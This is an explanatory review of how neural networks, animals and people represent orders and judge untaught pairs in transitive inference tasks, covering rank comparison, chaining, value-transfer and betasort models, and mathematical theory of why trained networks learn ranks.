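# How neural networks internally represent orderings and transitive relations

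## What are the ways to store an order, and how can they be told apart?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths until the network's outputs are right. Much of what networks learn concerns order, such as which of two numbers is larger, which event came first, or which animal is heavier. Psychologists have studied for over a century how people learn orders, and for several decades how animals do. Researchers now give neural networks the same tasks, with the advantage that they can read and change every internal quantity. The puzzle in all of this work is how a learner stores an order so that it can judge two items it has never seen compared.

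In mathematics, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. "Is heavier than" is the set of all pairs in which the first thing outweighs the second. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Is heavier than" is transitive, but "beats" in rock-paper-scissors is not. "Is an ancestor of" is also transitive, but it doesn't rank cousins relative to each other. A total order ranks every pair of items, without ties or cycles.

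### The seven-item test

An experimenter ranks seven items, A to G, with A at the top. The items are pictures or other arbitrary things that give no hint of their rank. Of the 21 possible pairs, the experimenter teaches only the six neighbouring ones (AB, BC, CD, DE, EF and FG), called premise pairs, by showing two items at a time and marking each choice right or wrong. Transitive inference is judging the 15 untaught pairs correctly from these six.

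Nine of the fifteen untrained pairs make a poor test because they include A or G. A wins every time it appears in training and G loses every time, so a learner that only counts wins will choose A over anything and anything over G. The five items in between each win half the time, so counting wins can't rank them against each other. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, call the six pairs without an end item (BD, CE, DF, BE, CF and BF) the critical pairs. They also explain that training on all 21 pairs would ruin the experiment, because A would then win more often than B, B more often than C, and so on, and counting wins would be enough to reproduce the order.

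### Three mechanisms

Pairwise lookup stores the answer to each taught pair separately, like a table with one row for AB and another for BC, but none for BD. Jensen and colleagues describe a reward-driven learner of this kind, which treats every pair as a separate situation. It starts at chance on any new pair, because what it learned about C when paired with B doesn't apply when C is paired with D. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a learner whose internal code is entirely specific to pairs, and find that it can fit any training data, including cycles, but cannot generalise.

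Rank comparison gives each item one number and chooses the item with the higher number. If A to G have the numbers 7 down to 1, B beats D because 6 is more than 4, even though the network was never trained on that pair. This involves no inference in the ordinary sense. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) points out that the order of the real numbers is already transitive, so if rank(A) exceeds rank(B) and rank(B) exceeds rank(C), then rank(A) exceeds rank(C). The same property makes a cycle impossible to represent, because an item's number would have to be larger than itself.

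Chaining stores the premise pairs and links them only when answering a question. To compare B with F, it links B above C, C above D, D above E and E above F. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, describe this as an algorithm. The learner starts at one of the two items, steps to a neighbour at random and keeps going in that direction. If it reaches the other item, the direction of the first step gives the answer. If it reaches the end of the list, the other item must lie on the opposite side, and the answer is the reverse. Research on people makes a similar distinction. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* contrasts models in which each element acquires its own value with accounts that rely on more explicit memory.

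The methods differ in how much storage and computation they need. For a hundred items, ranks take 100 numbers of about seven bits each, while a complete table of pairs takes 4,950 yes-or-no facts of one bit each. The table is about seven times larger, and the gap widens as the list grows. Chaining stores only the 99 premise pairs but leaves the work of linking them until a question is asked. Working out ranks takes a pass through the whole list, but each question then needs only one comparison, so ranks are worth working out for an order that is used repeatedly.

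A network can also mix mechanisms. In Cheng and Lippl's model the score for item j against item k is

r(j) − r(k) + t(j,k),

where r is an item's rank and t is a correction for that particular pair, active only if the pair was in the training set. The ranks come from an additive representation, which codes the two items separately. The correction comes from a conjunctive one, which codes the pair as a unit. Without t the model is pure rank comparison, and without r it is a lookup table.

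### What each mechanism predicts

| | Pairwise lookup | Rank comparison | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught pairs | Chance | Correct | Correct if the walk finishes |
| Accuracy as distance grows | No trend among untaught pairs | Rises | Falls |
| Time as distance grows | No trend | Flat or falling | Rises |
| A cycle | Holds it exactly | Cannot fit it | Gives conflicting answers |

The symbolic distance between two items is the number of steps from one to the other, so it is one for AB, four for BF and six for AG. In the symbolic distance effect, answers are more accurate or faster for items further apart. Rank comparison produces this effect when the comparison is noisy. Russin and colleagues give the probability of a correct answer at distance d as Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 3, the value they use for illustration,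 the learner gets about 63% of neighbouring pairs right and about 98% of pairs six steps apart. It should therefore do worst on neighbouring pairs, even though those are the pairs it practised.

If the learner chains premise pairs together, accuracy should instead fall as the items get further apart. Zentall (2023) explains in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* that the learner must then consult more pairs and has more chances to make a mistake. In Russin and colleagues' model, mistakes happen when the learner runs out of steps. It can take between one and five, a limit drawn at random, and guesses if the walk has not ended by then. The seven items they test lie within a list of nine. Under these assumptions, accuracy is 85% for items two steps apart and 75% for items six apart, a "reversed" distance effect. The fall is gentle because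 half the walks start in the wrong direction, and when the items are far apart, those walks soon end by reaching the end of the list.

Response time is a slightly less clear guide. Working through a chain takes longer as the chain grows, while a single comparison of ranks takes the same time at any distance, at least according to Russin and colleagues. But in networks that respond only when an output has built up to a threshold, a larger difference in rank can produce a faster response. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (Kay, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) measured response time this way in recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another so that activity unfolds over time. Response times that stay flat or fall with distance are therefore both consistent with rank comparison, and times that rise with distance are evidence against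 it.

A second regularity is the terminal-item effect, in which learners answer more accurately on pairs that include the first or last item. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because a learner can produce it just by counting how often each item wins. It also confounds the distance effect, since every pair five or six steps apart in a seven-item list contains A or G, and a learner that knows only about the ends will appear to improve with distance. A cleaner test of the distance effect compares only the six critical pairs, which exclude A and G and range from two steps apart (BD, CE, DF) to four (BF).

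A more drastic test is to add "G above A" to the six premises, which turns the list into a cycle. Lookup can store the seventh fact like any other, but no assignment of ranks satisfies all seven. A learner that chains premises can still recall each taught pair, but its answer for B and E now depends on where it starts. If it starts at B, it goes through C and D and concludes that B is above E. If it starts at E, it goes through F, G and A and concludes that E is above B.

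### Why a right answer is not enough

A correct choice of B over D is evidence against pure lookup, but many different algorithms can produce above-chance answers on untaught pairs, so Jensen and colleagues look for clues in the pattern of errors. One of the models they simulated, REMERGE, has a unit for each pair it was trained on and no representation of the list as a whole. When B and D are presented, activity spreads from B to the unit for BC, then to C, the unit for CD, and finally D. This process resembles chaining, and it produced above-chance accuracy on some critical pairs. Beyond two steps, however, the model's accuracy was close to chance, whereas animals usually do better on pairs that are further apart.

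Success on the taught pairs is even less informative. Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks of one type, in which only the recurrent connections could change and training imposed few constraints. All 200 answered every taught pair correctly, but only 65 also answered every untaught pair correctly.

A network that gets all 21 pairs right shows no distance effect in its accuracy, so Kay and colleagues added noise to their successful networks until they made mistakes, then examined which pairs the networks got wrong. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) instead trains transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and tests them on pairs further apart, which requires combining more intermediate relations.

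It also matters whether the network learns the premises during training or gets them from the prompt. In-weights learning changes the network's stored parameters, chiefly its connection strengths, so the order persists after training. In-context learning uses information in the prompt, the text or other input that accompanies the question, and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* tests both with the same seven-item task. In the in-weights version, seven images of handwritten characters keep one fixed order throughout training, and the context shows only unrelated pairs. In the in-context version, every training sequence lists all the neighbouring pairs with their answers but shuffles the ranks, so memorising any one order is useless. Russin and colleagues expect rank comparison in the first case and chaining in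 the second, because ranks are not worth computing for an order that will never return. Averaging the distance effect over both kinds of question could cancel it out, and the result would then match neither rank comparison nor chaining.

### Looking inside the network

A network's behaviour can narrow down the ways it might be storing an order. To go further, researchers examine its internal activity, using basic tools that all describe that activity geometrically.

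Each of Kay and colleagues' networks has 100 recurrent units, so the activity of the network at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. Item B puts the network at one point and item D at another. A direction in this space is defined by 100 weights, one for each unit, and the network's position along that direction is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* computes an item's rank as this kind of weighted sum, and adjusts the weights whenever two items come out in the wrong order or too close together.

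A rank direction is a direction along which items lie in order of rank, so a network can compare two items by subtracting one position from the other. According to *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, once each item has the right position along a decision axis, this subtraction immediately works for pairs the network was never trained on. Items further apart in rank have a larger difference in position, so noise is less likely to flip the answer.

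States with 100 dimensions can't be plotted directly, but principal component analysis can reduce them to a few dimensions. It finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the most tightly constrained of Kay and colleagues' fully trainable networks, three such directions captured about 98% of the variation, so a three-dimensional plot lost very little. In one example, the plot showed the responses to the first item lined up by rank. However, the directions of greatest variation in a large language model may have nothing to do with rank.

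A linear probe tests whether a chosen quantity, here rank, can be read from a network's activity. The experimenter records the activity for items of known rank and fits the weights that best predict rank from it. With seven recorded states and 100 units, some set of weights will fit almost any ranks, even scrambled ones, so Russin and colleagues tested their probes on items they had left out of the fitting. Even a probe that predicts those items well shows only that an experimenter can read rank from the activity, and the network itself may not use that information.

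Testing whether a network uses a stored order requires a causal intervention, a deliberate change to its internal activity while it runs. Russin and colleagues multiply an item's coordinate along the rank direction by 0 to erase it, or by −1 to invert it. If the answers depend on comparing those coordinates, erasing them should push accuracy towards chance and inverting them should push it below chance. The team can also write in a new order by moving each item to the coordinate of a different rank, and the answers should then follow that order. Because almost any damage might spoil a network's answers, they make matching edits along random directions as a control. To test for chaining, they disable the attention heads that draw most heavily on the relevant premises while the model reasons. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

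## How do animals and people judge pairs they were never taught?

### From children to hens

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget put the problem to children in words. He believed they couldn't solve it before about the age of seven, when on his theory they begin to understand rules of logic. *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2023) reports that only two out of 37 succeeded in one spoken version. In 1971 Bryant and Trabasso argued that young children might fail because they forget the premises, regardless of their logical ability. A three-item problem also allows only one test pair, the end items A and C. So, as Zentall recounts, Bryant and Trabasso trained children extensively on four pairs of rods of different lengths, AB, BC, CD and DE, and then asked about B and D. Children as young as four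 could answer correctly.

This design needs no language, so in 1977 McGonigle and Chalmers used it with squirrel monkeys. They taught the monkeys the same four pairs by rewarding the choice of the earlier item, then tested all ten possible pairs. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) report in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* that the monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children, and that at least 20 species have some form of the ability. Zentall's list includes chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, pinyon jays, hooded crows, chicks and fish. Some researchers think the ability evolved for keeping track of social rank. Zentall doubts it, because pigeons pass readily though they aren't especially social, and because an animal judging coloured lights isn't part of the order itself, as it would be in a social group.

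The list of species doesn't show how often animals fail. Nineteen cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, failed when tested on a five-item list without extensive initial training (Bonin and Bshary, 2023, *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail*). Even in species that pass, some individuals never learn the premises.

*Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* (Degrande, Amichaud and colleagues, 2024) shows both the success and the failures. It used six items, which give three untaught pairs without an end item (BD, BE and CE), while five items give only BD. The items were coloured shapes on cards, and each of the six hens had her own order. A hen pecked one of two cards and got three mealworms if she was right. She learned AB, then BC and so on, with sessions in between that mixed all the pairs learned so far. To move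 on, she had to score at least 75% in two sessions running, or 90% in one. One hen never managed AB and BC in the same session, and another failed once all five pairs were mixed. The other four finished training in about 51 sessions on average.

Each of the four hens then had 36 unrewarded trials on BD, BE and CE, mixed with reminders of the premise pairs. They chose correctly on 72%, 81%, 83% and 94% of these trials, all above chance. In the first 12 trials, one hen was right every time and another ten times, but the other two were right only seven times each, close to chance.

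The median score was 100% for BE, 83% for BD and 66% for CE. The high score for BE looks like a symbolic distance effect, although with only four birds the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Distance can't explain why the score for CE was lower than for BD, since both pairs are two steps apart. Degrande and colleagues suspect that the hens didn't all solve the task in the same way. The best hen, Dion, was nearly perfect on all three pairs and showed no sign of relying on the end items. The weakest, Daenerys, chose much as one would predict from her history of rewards.

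### How rewards alone could produce the right choice

Replacing "taller" with food made the task usable with any animal that can choose between two things. It also gave the animal a reason to like some items more than others, and associative theories hold that this liking alone explains its choices. B and D are each rewarded in one training pair and not in the other, but how often the animal experiences each outcome depends on what it chooses. Choosing A always brings food, so the animal soon stops choosing B when A is present, and few of its choices of B go unrewarded. It is slower to stop choosing D when C is present, because C is rewarded only some of the time. By the end of training, B may have a better record of rewards than D, even if the experimenter showed both equally often.

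Value transfer adds another source of difference. On this theory, which von Fersen, Wynne and Delius applied to pigeons in 1991, an item gains value from the company it keeps. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, use a formula that amounts to

V(item) = R(item) + a × V(the winner it appears with),

where R is the item's own rate of reward and a, between 0.1 and 0.5, sets how much of the winner's value rubs off. In a five-item list R is 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E. With a = 0.2 the values are:

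| Item | Own value | Transferred value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 1.000 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1.000 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.700 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.640 | 0.628 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 × 0.628 | 0.126 |

B's value is 0.072 higher than D's, so an animal that picks the item with the higher value will choose B, even though nothing in the calculation refers to an order. The difference is always small, peaking at about 0.08 when a is near 0.27 and falling to zero at a = 0.5, where the values of A, B, C and D are all exactly 1.

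Leads also shrink further down the list. In the hens' six-item list, E is a middle item with a value of 0.626, so C leads it by only 0.014, while B leads D by 0.072 and E by 0.074. Value transfer therefore predicts that CE should be the hardest of the three pairs, and it was. If the ranks were evenly spaced, CE and BD would be equally hard. Degrande and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the difficulty of CE, that the hens had learned EF last and so had recently been rewarded for choosing E.

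There is direct evidence that an item gains value from being paired with a rewarded one. Zentall and Sherburne trained pigeons on two unconnected pairs. In one pair, A was always rewarded and B never was, while in the other, C was rewarded half the time and D never was. The birds preferred B to D, although neither had ever been rewarded and no order linked them. But pigeons don't seem to need this transfer of value to prefer B. Weaver and colleagues arranged a five-item list so that A and C were rewarded equally often and should have passed equal value to B and D, and their pigeons still preferred B. Zentall nevertheless favours the associative account, because models based on reward history fit most of the published data if the modeller chooses suitable parameters. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, since the parameters can change from one experiment to the next.

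Zentall also argues that people may do the same. In one experiment, people who learned by trial and error reliably chose B over D, and their success didn't correlate with whether they had noticed an order. Jensen and colleagues cite another experiment in which participants who hadn't noticed the order performed at chance.

The sharpest dispute about reward history concerns insects. Paper wasps learned four premise pairs made from five colours, with one colour in each pair linked to an electric shock. Afterwards they preferred B to D. Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, object that the wasps moved freely, so nobody controlled how often each wasp experienced each outcome. They strapped honey bees into tubes and delivered odours and sugar on a fixed schedule. In five groups of 40 to 44 bees, trained on the pairs in various sequences,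 the bees extended their tongues most often to the odour that always came before sugar and least often to the one that never did. They responded equally to B and D. But this design presented odours one at a time, both in training and in the test, so no bee had to compare two. An earlier experiment did give free-flying bees a choice between B and D in a maze, and they had no preference either.

Value transfer assigns each item one number and picks the item with the higher number. This is rank comparison by the previous section's definition, so the dispute is about where the numbers come from. They may be left over from past rewards, or they may be positions that an animal can keep even when reward favors the opposite order. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues concede in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* (2013) that if "associative strength" merely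 replaces "linear position", the models differ only in wording. The useful experiments are therefore those in which reward and rank predict different choices.

### Pulling reward and rank apart

One way to test whether reward history explains these choices is to reward a low-ranking item far more often than a high-ranking one. Lazareva and Wasserman taught pigeons a five-item list, then gave them hundreds of extra trials on DE alone, so that D had been rewarded much more often than B. The birds still chose B over D, just as reliably as birds without the extra trials. The associative models the researchers simulated, including value transfer, fell to chance or switched to D. In a later pigeon experiment, some birds kept choosing B and others changed to D, and the experimenters labelled them "relational" and "associative" respectively.

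Jensen and colleagues tried the same idea in 2017 with three macaques and 33 students, but put the extra trials at the start. The session began with FG, the last pair of a seven-item list, shown 40 times to the monkeys and 20 times to the students. The next trials paired F with new items from higher up the list. A learner that goes by reward should keep choosing F. The students chose F about 80% of the time on the first such trial, then quickly corrected themselves. The monkeys chose F less than half the time on that first trial, although choosing it had reliably earned them a reward until then.

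So here the people behaved like reward learners and the monkeys didn't, probably because the monkeys had practiced. Each monkey completed 20 to 76 of these sessions, with new pictures each time, and could have learned that the item from the opening block is the wrong choice when paired with a new one. Jensen and colleagues call this a representation of the task, though an associative theorist could call it a preference for new pictures, built up by reward. Neither description concerns the order of the seven items. Both species still learned the full list despite the head start for F, but by then feedback on F's other pairs had given them a direct reason to choose it less often. Lazareva and Wasserman's pigeons provide better evidence because their extra trials came immediately before the test.

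In 2018, Camarena and colleagues overtrained ten pigeons on a premise in the middle of the list. After ordinary training, the pigeons chose correctly on 87% of BC trials but only 40% of CD trials, which was no better than chance. They still preferred B to D. The birds then had one session of CD alone and two with all the pairs. Their score on CD rose to 79% and their score on BC fell to 47%, but they still preferred B to D.

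At each test the birds were guessing on either BC or CD, which is hard to explain by chaining, since chaining needs both pairs to get from B to D. Any kind of scale can explain it, because B is still above D if B is well above C and C is level with D, or if B is level with C and C is above D. It is harder to tell whether the scale holds reward or rank. When Camarena and colleagues fitted the value-transfer formula to their birds' data, the best value of a was close to zero, where zero means no transfer. But extra CD trials reward C rather than D, so they are less likely to weaken a preference for B over D than extra DE trials are. Every bird also had green as B and yellow as D, so a liking for green would give the same result. The researchers reply that in earlier pigeon studies it made little difference which colour was assigned to which position.

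Another approach is to teach the order in a task where reward doesn't favour the earlier items. In the 2013 study, Jensen and colleagues showed three macaques five photographs at once, in scrambled positions on a touchscreen. A monkey got a food pellet only after touching all five in the correct order. Every item therefore contributed equally to every reward, and if closeness to the pellet matters, the last item should have benefited most. After four days, the monkeys began choosing between two photographs at a time, from a nine-item list that alternated the five familiar photographs with four new ones. On pairs of familiar photographs, they were close to their best from the first trial, and more accurate when the items were further apart in the list. They learned the pairs of new photographs only gradually.

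Transfer also worked in the other direction. Monkeys that had learned a five-item list from pairs then learned to touch its items in order about twice as fast as they did with a new list. This result is less telling because the monkeys had trained on all ten pairs, so they could have touched the photographs in order of how often each had been the correct choice. The transfer from touching to choosing is much harder to explain by reward, at least for theories in which an item gains value only when a reward follows it closely. An associative theorist can loosen that requirement, but the resulting "value" then behaves just like a position.

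Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2023) report in *Probabilistic reinforcement precludes transitive inference* that pigeons have trouble judging untaught pairs when rewards are unreliable. In the experiment on individual differences, they rewarded seven pigeons for 80% of right choices and 20% of wrong ones. In the first test, the birds chose B over D 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. Five other pigeons, trained with rates of 70% and 30%, chose B 64% of the time in their first test, again not reliably above chance. The researchers had expected the birds to prefer B if reward history were all that mattered, since the earlier item in each training pair was still rewarded more often.

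Most of the birds never learned the premises, so this result should not be read as a failure of inference. They had just learned to avoid C in the pair BC. When CD came next, they kept avoiding C, and choosing D was rewarded often enough to sustain the habit. In the 80% experiment, the five birds that failed this stage were choosing correctly only about 6% of the time by the end of it. They treated C as ranking below D, so they had no reason to rank B above D. The two birds that did learn CD preferred B to D in the first test, though not in the second. Three macaques in another laboratory also managed to order items when rewards were unreliable.

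The failures count against the simplest reward-tally explanation. In both experiments, B had a better overall record than D for every pigeon going into the first test, so on that record alone the birds should have preferred B. An associative theorist can answer that recent strength matters more than the total. By the end of training, the birds in the 80% experiment chose B over C and D over E more than 95% of the time, so B and D may have been equally strong.

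### Betasort

An animal might learn only from reward and still keep an order that reward can't easily distort. Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015), in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*, built betasort, a model that does this. It gives each item two numbers, U and L, which count evidence that the item belongs near the upper or lower end of a line. The item's position is U/(U + L), and the larger the two numbers are, the more certain the position. To choose between two items, the model draws a random position for each, with more spread when the item's position is less certain, and picks the item with the higher draw.

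After each choice, the model lets old evidence fade, and it fades faster when mistakes are frequent. An item with U = 20 and L = 10 might drop to 18 and 9, which keeps its position at two-thirds but makes that position less certain. If the choice was right, the model then adds one unit of evidence to every item, split so that no position moves. In this example, U gains two-thirds and L gains one-third. If the choice was wrong, the model moves items. When it wrongly picks E over C, it moves C up and E down. It also moves A and B up and F and G down, because they lie outside the pair. D lies between C and E and stays where it is.

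Unlike ordinary associative models, betasort also adjusts items that aren't on the screen. Jensen and colleagues used a seven-item list to compare it with Q-learning, a standard reward-driven method that updates only the items present. After training on neighbouring pairs alone, three macaques were still near chance on the pairs in the middle of the list. Yet they chose correctly more often than not on untaught pairs, and did better when the items were further apart. Betasort reproduced this pattern, while Q-learning stayed at exactly 50% on every critical pair. A version of betasort that didn't adjust absent items reached no more than 60%.

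The fit wasn't perfect. Betasort's accuracy differed significantly from the monkeys' on five of the 21 pairs, compared with six for the version without absent items and nine for Q-learning. It differed from the accuracy of 19 students on nine pairs, mainly because the students learned the neighbouring pairs much faster than any of the models did. Jensen and colleagues think the students were also memorising those pairs by rote, using some pairwise lookup alongside their ranks.

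Betasort can also preserve the order through massed training. In a simulation with 200 extra trials on FG, the model occasionally chose G by mistake, which raised F along with every item above the pair, so the order held. The version that ignored absent items lost the order. Jensen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that storing certainty as well as position helps when an item is introduced late. If a learner knows A, C, D, E and F well and then meets B, a single score for B can't show how uncertain its position still is.

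Betasort combines parts of both sides of the old dispute. It learns by trial and error from reward, with simple arithmetic and no logical steps, as in associative theories, but it learns positions on a line, as their opponents propose. It can't explain where the assumption of a single order comes from, because that assumption is built in. The rule that items above the pair should move up makes sense only if all the items are already assumed to lie on one line.

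### Different rankings from the same pairs

People seem to make the same assumption, even when they get the order wrong. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, taught 77 people eight of the 28 pairs in an eight-item list. The items were pictures standing for films, and bars showed how much more one film had earned than the other. Each of these eight pairs appeared only four times. Participants then judged all 28 pairs ten times each, without feedback, and nobody told them to work out a full ranking.

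Average accuracy followed the familiar pattern, higher for items further apart and for items near the ends, and Q-learning reproduced both effects. But on 15 of the 28 pairs, people split into those who nearly always got the pair right and those who nearly always got it wrong. On the third item against the fourth, for example, average accuracy was 67%, but few people scored close to that.

Only eight of the 77 people got every pair right more often than not. Of the other 69, 64 had rankings that were wrong but self-consistent, with no cycles. The same was true of 26 people in a further group of 27, whose brain activity the team also recorded.

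Pairwise lookup can't easily produce this pattern. If people had stored or guessed each pair separately, their errors would have formed cycles, as they did when Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's answers. The result fits people comparing ranks and having some of the ranks wrong. In simulations of the same task, Q-learning and betasort mostly arrived at the correct overall ranking but made scattered errors that contradicted one another.

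Liu and colleagues conclude that people actively impose a global order on sparse evidence, and that noise in separate item values can't account for the pattern. The first claim may be right, but the second depends on when the noise occurs. In the Q-learning simulations, errors vary from one choice to the next. But a person who misjudged a few items while learning, and then compared the resulting values consistently, would also make stable errors that never form a cycle.

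The taught pairs allowed such differences. The third item ranked four units below the seventh, and the fourth ranked three units below the seventh, so people had to compare those distances to work out that the fourth ranked above the third. Someone who remembered which item won each pair, but not by how much, could have put either one higher without contradicting what they had learned. The sequence in which people saw the pairs didn't explain which ranking they ended up with, and Liu and colleagues leave open what does.

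## Why can learning neighbouring pairs produce a full ranking?

Betasort works because Jensen and colleagues built in the assumption that all the items lie on one line. Ordinary learning methods make no such assumption, yet many can turn a few neighbouring pairs into a full ranking. The explanation is mathematical and depends on how a network codes a pair of items and on training's tendency to favour small weights, or connection strengths.

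### One number for each item

The simplest learner of this kind keeps one number for each item and scores a pair by subtracting one number from the other. The score should be 1 for AB, BC and the other taught pairs, and −1 when those pairs are reversed. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues apply least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, to this task. The calculation produces ordered ranks, a rule for comparing two items by subtraction, and correct answers on untaught pairs, even though nothing in it refers to transitivity or to a list.

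The seven-item list shows why. Six scores of 1 require six gaps of 1, so the ranks of A to G could be 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. The score for B against D is then

r(B) − r(D) = [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(D)] = 1 + 1 = 2,

because C cancels out. This is the answer that chaining would give, but the linking took place during training.

How a learner gets there by small steps is less obvious, because B through F each win exactly as often as they lose. Suppose all seven numbers start at zero. On each sweep through the six pairs, the learner subtracts each pair's score from 1, then raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's by a tenth of the result.

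| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one sweep | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| After two | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.010 | −0.190 |
| After three | 0.272 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.027 | −0.272 |

In the first sweep only the end items move, because the pushes on every other item cancel. A is now higher, so the gap between A and B is closer to its target than the gap between B and C. In the second sweep, AB therefore pushes B down less than BC pushes it up, and B rises. B's rise causes C to rise in the same way in the third sweep. The order spreads inwards from both ends and is correct throughout after three sweeps, long before any gap is close to 1.

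### When a network can also memorise pairs

A network's hidden units, which lie between input and output, usually respond in part to particular combinations of items rather than to each item separately. A unit that is active only for B and C together lets the network memorise that pair without affecting any other. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when a network can both treat items separately and memorise pairs. Their main results concern networks in which training adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output.

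All that matters about the hidden units is how similarly they respond to different pairs. To compute the similarity of two pairs, one multiplies each unit's response to the first by its response to the second and adds up the products. If the hidden units favour no particular item, the similarity can take only three values: s₂ for a pair compared with itself, s₁ for two pairs that share one item in the same position, such as BC and BD, and s₀ for all other pairs. BC and CD have similarity s₀ because C is second in one pair and first in the other.

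Cheng and Lippl show that every code of this kind is equivalent to a very simple one. It has a unit for each item in first place, a unit for each item in second place, a unit for each pair, and one unit that is always on. Training presents every taught pair in both orders, with opposite answers, so the unit that is always on ends up with no influence, and each item's weight in second place is the negative of its weight in first place. This leaves the score r(j) − r(k) + t(j,k), which is the rank difference plus a correction for the particular pair. The unit for an untaught pair such as BD is never active in training, so it gains no weight and the answer depends only on the ranks.

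A single number, the conjunctivity factor, describes the balance between the two kinds of code:

α = 1 − 2(s₁ − s₀)/(s₂ − s₀).

Suppose s₂ is 1 and s₀ is 0. If s₁ is 0.5, sharing one of two items gives exactly half the full similarity, and α is 0. If s₁ is 0, the network's responses to BC and BD are no more similar than its responses to BC and EF, and α is 1. Cheng and Lippl give a typical α of roughly 0 to 0.3 for networks with one hidden layer. For networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive input and otherwise output zero, α is about 0.15.

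As α increases from 0 to 1, the network changes from pure rank comparison, with no pair units, to a lookup table made only of pair units. For any α below 1, it gets the sign right on every untaught pair, as long as the taught pairs form an order without exceptions.

### The cheapest way to fit the pairs

When α lies between 0 and 1, a network can fit the six taught pairs with ranks alone, with memorised corrections alone, or with any of infinitely many mixtures of the two. Training favours small weights, and this determines which solution the network learns. Engineers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Cheng and Lippl note that even without a penalty, gradient descent (the usual method of many small corrective steps) finds the smallest weights that fit the data, provided the output weights start at zero.

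Cheng and Lippl express the size of the weights as a cost:

cost = 2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/α × (sum of squared corrections),

where the second sum counts each taught pair once. A unit that responds faintly needs a large weight to have much effect, so corrections are expensive when α is small and ranks are expensive when α is close to 1.

It would be easy to conclude that networks rank items because memorising is the more expensive option. For a ReLU network and seven items, the reverse is true:

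| How the network fits the six pairs (α = 0.15) | Ranks | Corrections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Ranks only | 65.9 | 0 | 65.9 |
| Cheapest mixture | 8.9 | 15.1 | 24.0 |

The penalty depends on the squares of the ranks, so ranks from 3 to −3 add a lot to it because the end items are far from zero. Small ranks add very little. Suppose a network that starts from pure memorisation gives the items ranks of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and so on down to −0.3. This adds only about 0.7 to the penalty, but it shrinks all six corrections by a tenth, which reduces the penalty by 7.6. The same argument works for any α below 1, because small enough ranks always add less to the penalty than they remove. The solution with the lowest penalty therefore always contains some ranking, and that ranking carries over to pairs the network has never seen.

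Lippl and colleagues' theory also gives the ranks exactly. In the form that Cheng and Lippl state, item j in a list of N has the rank

r(j) = sinh((m − j)λ) / [sinh(mλ) − sinh((m − 1)λ)], with m = (N + 1)/2 and cosh λ = (1 + p)/(1 − α).

Here p is the strength of any explicit penalty on the weights, measured relative to s₂ − s₀. Sinh (hyperbolic sine) always increases, so the ranks are always in the right order. It is also flattest around zero, so the ranks are closest together in the middle of the list. With α = 0.15, no penalty and seven items, A to G have ranks of about 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.62 and −1.20.

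The sign can be right, though, while the margin is too small to be reliable. At α = 0.9, B still beats D, but only by 0.003, and a little noise would hide the difference. Margins can also be small in long lists, even at moderate values of α. In a list of 20 items with α = 0.15, the first item beats the third by 0.87, but the ninth beats the eleventh by only 0.012. By this formula, a network that partly memorises its pairs should be close to guessing in the middle of a long list.

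### Singh's proof of equal gaps

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) starts from the items instead of the pairs. A transformer represents each item by an embedding, a learned list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Singh assumes that the network compares items by their scores, which are their positions along one fixed direction in this space. Training must make each item's score exceed that of the item just below it by at least some margin, say 1. Among the embeddings that satisfy this, Singh looks for those with the smallest sum of squared lengths, because weight decay, a routine part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, favours short arrows.

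The proof first splits each arrow into a part along the comparison direction and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds length but does not affect the score, so in the best solution it is zero and all the items lie on a single line. The margins then force the items into the correct order along that line.

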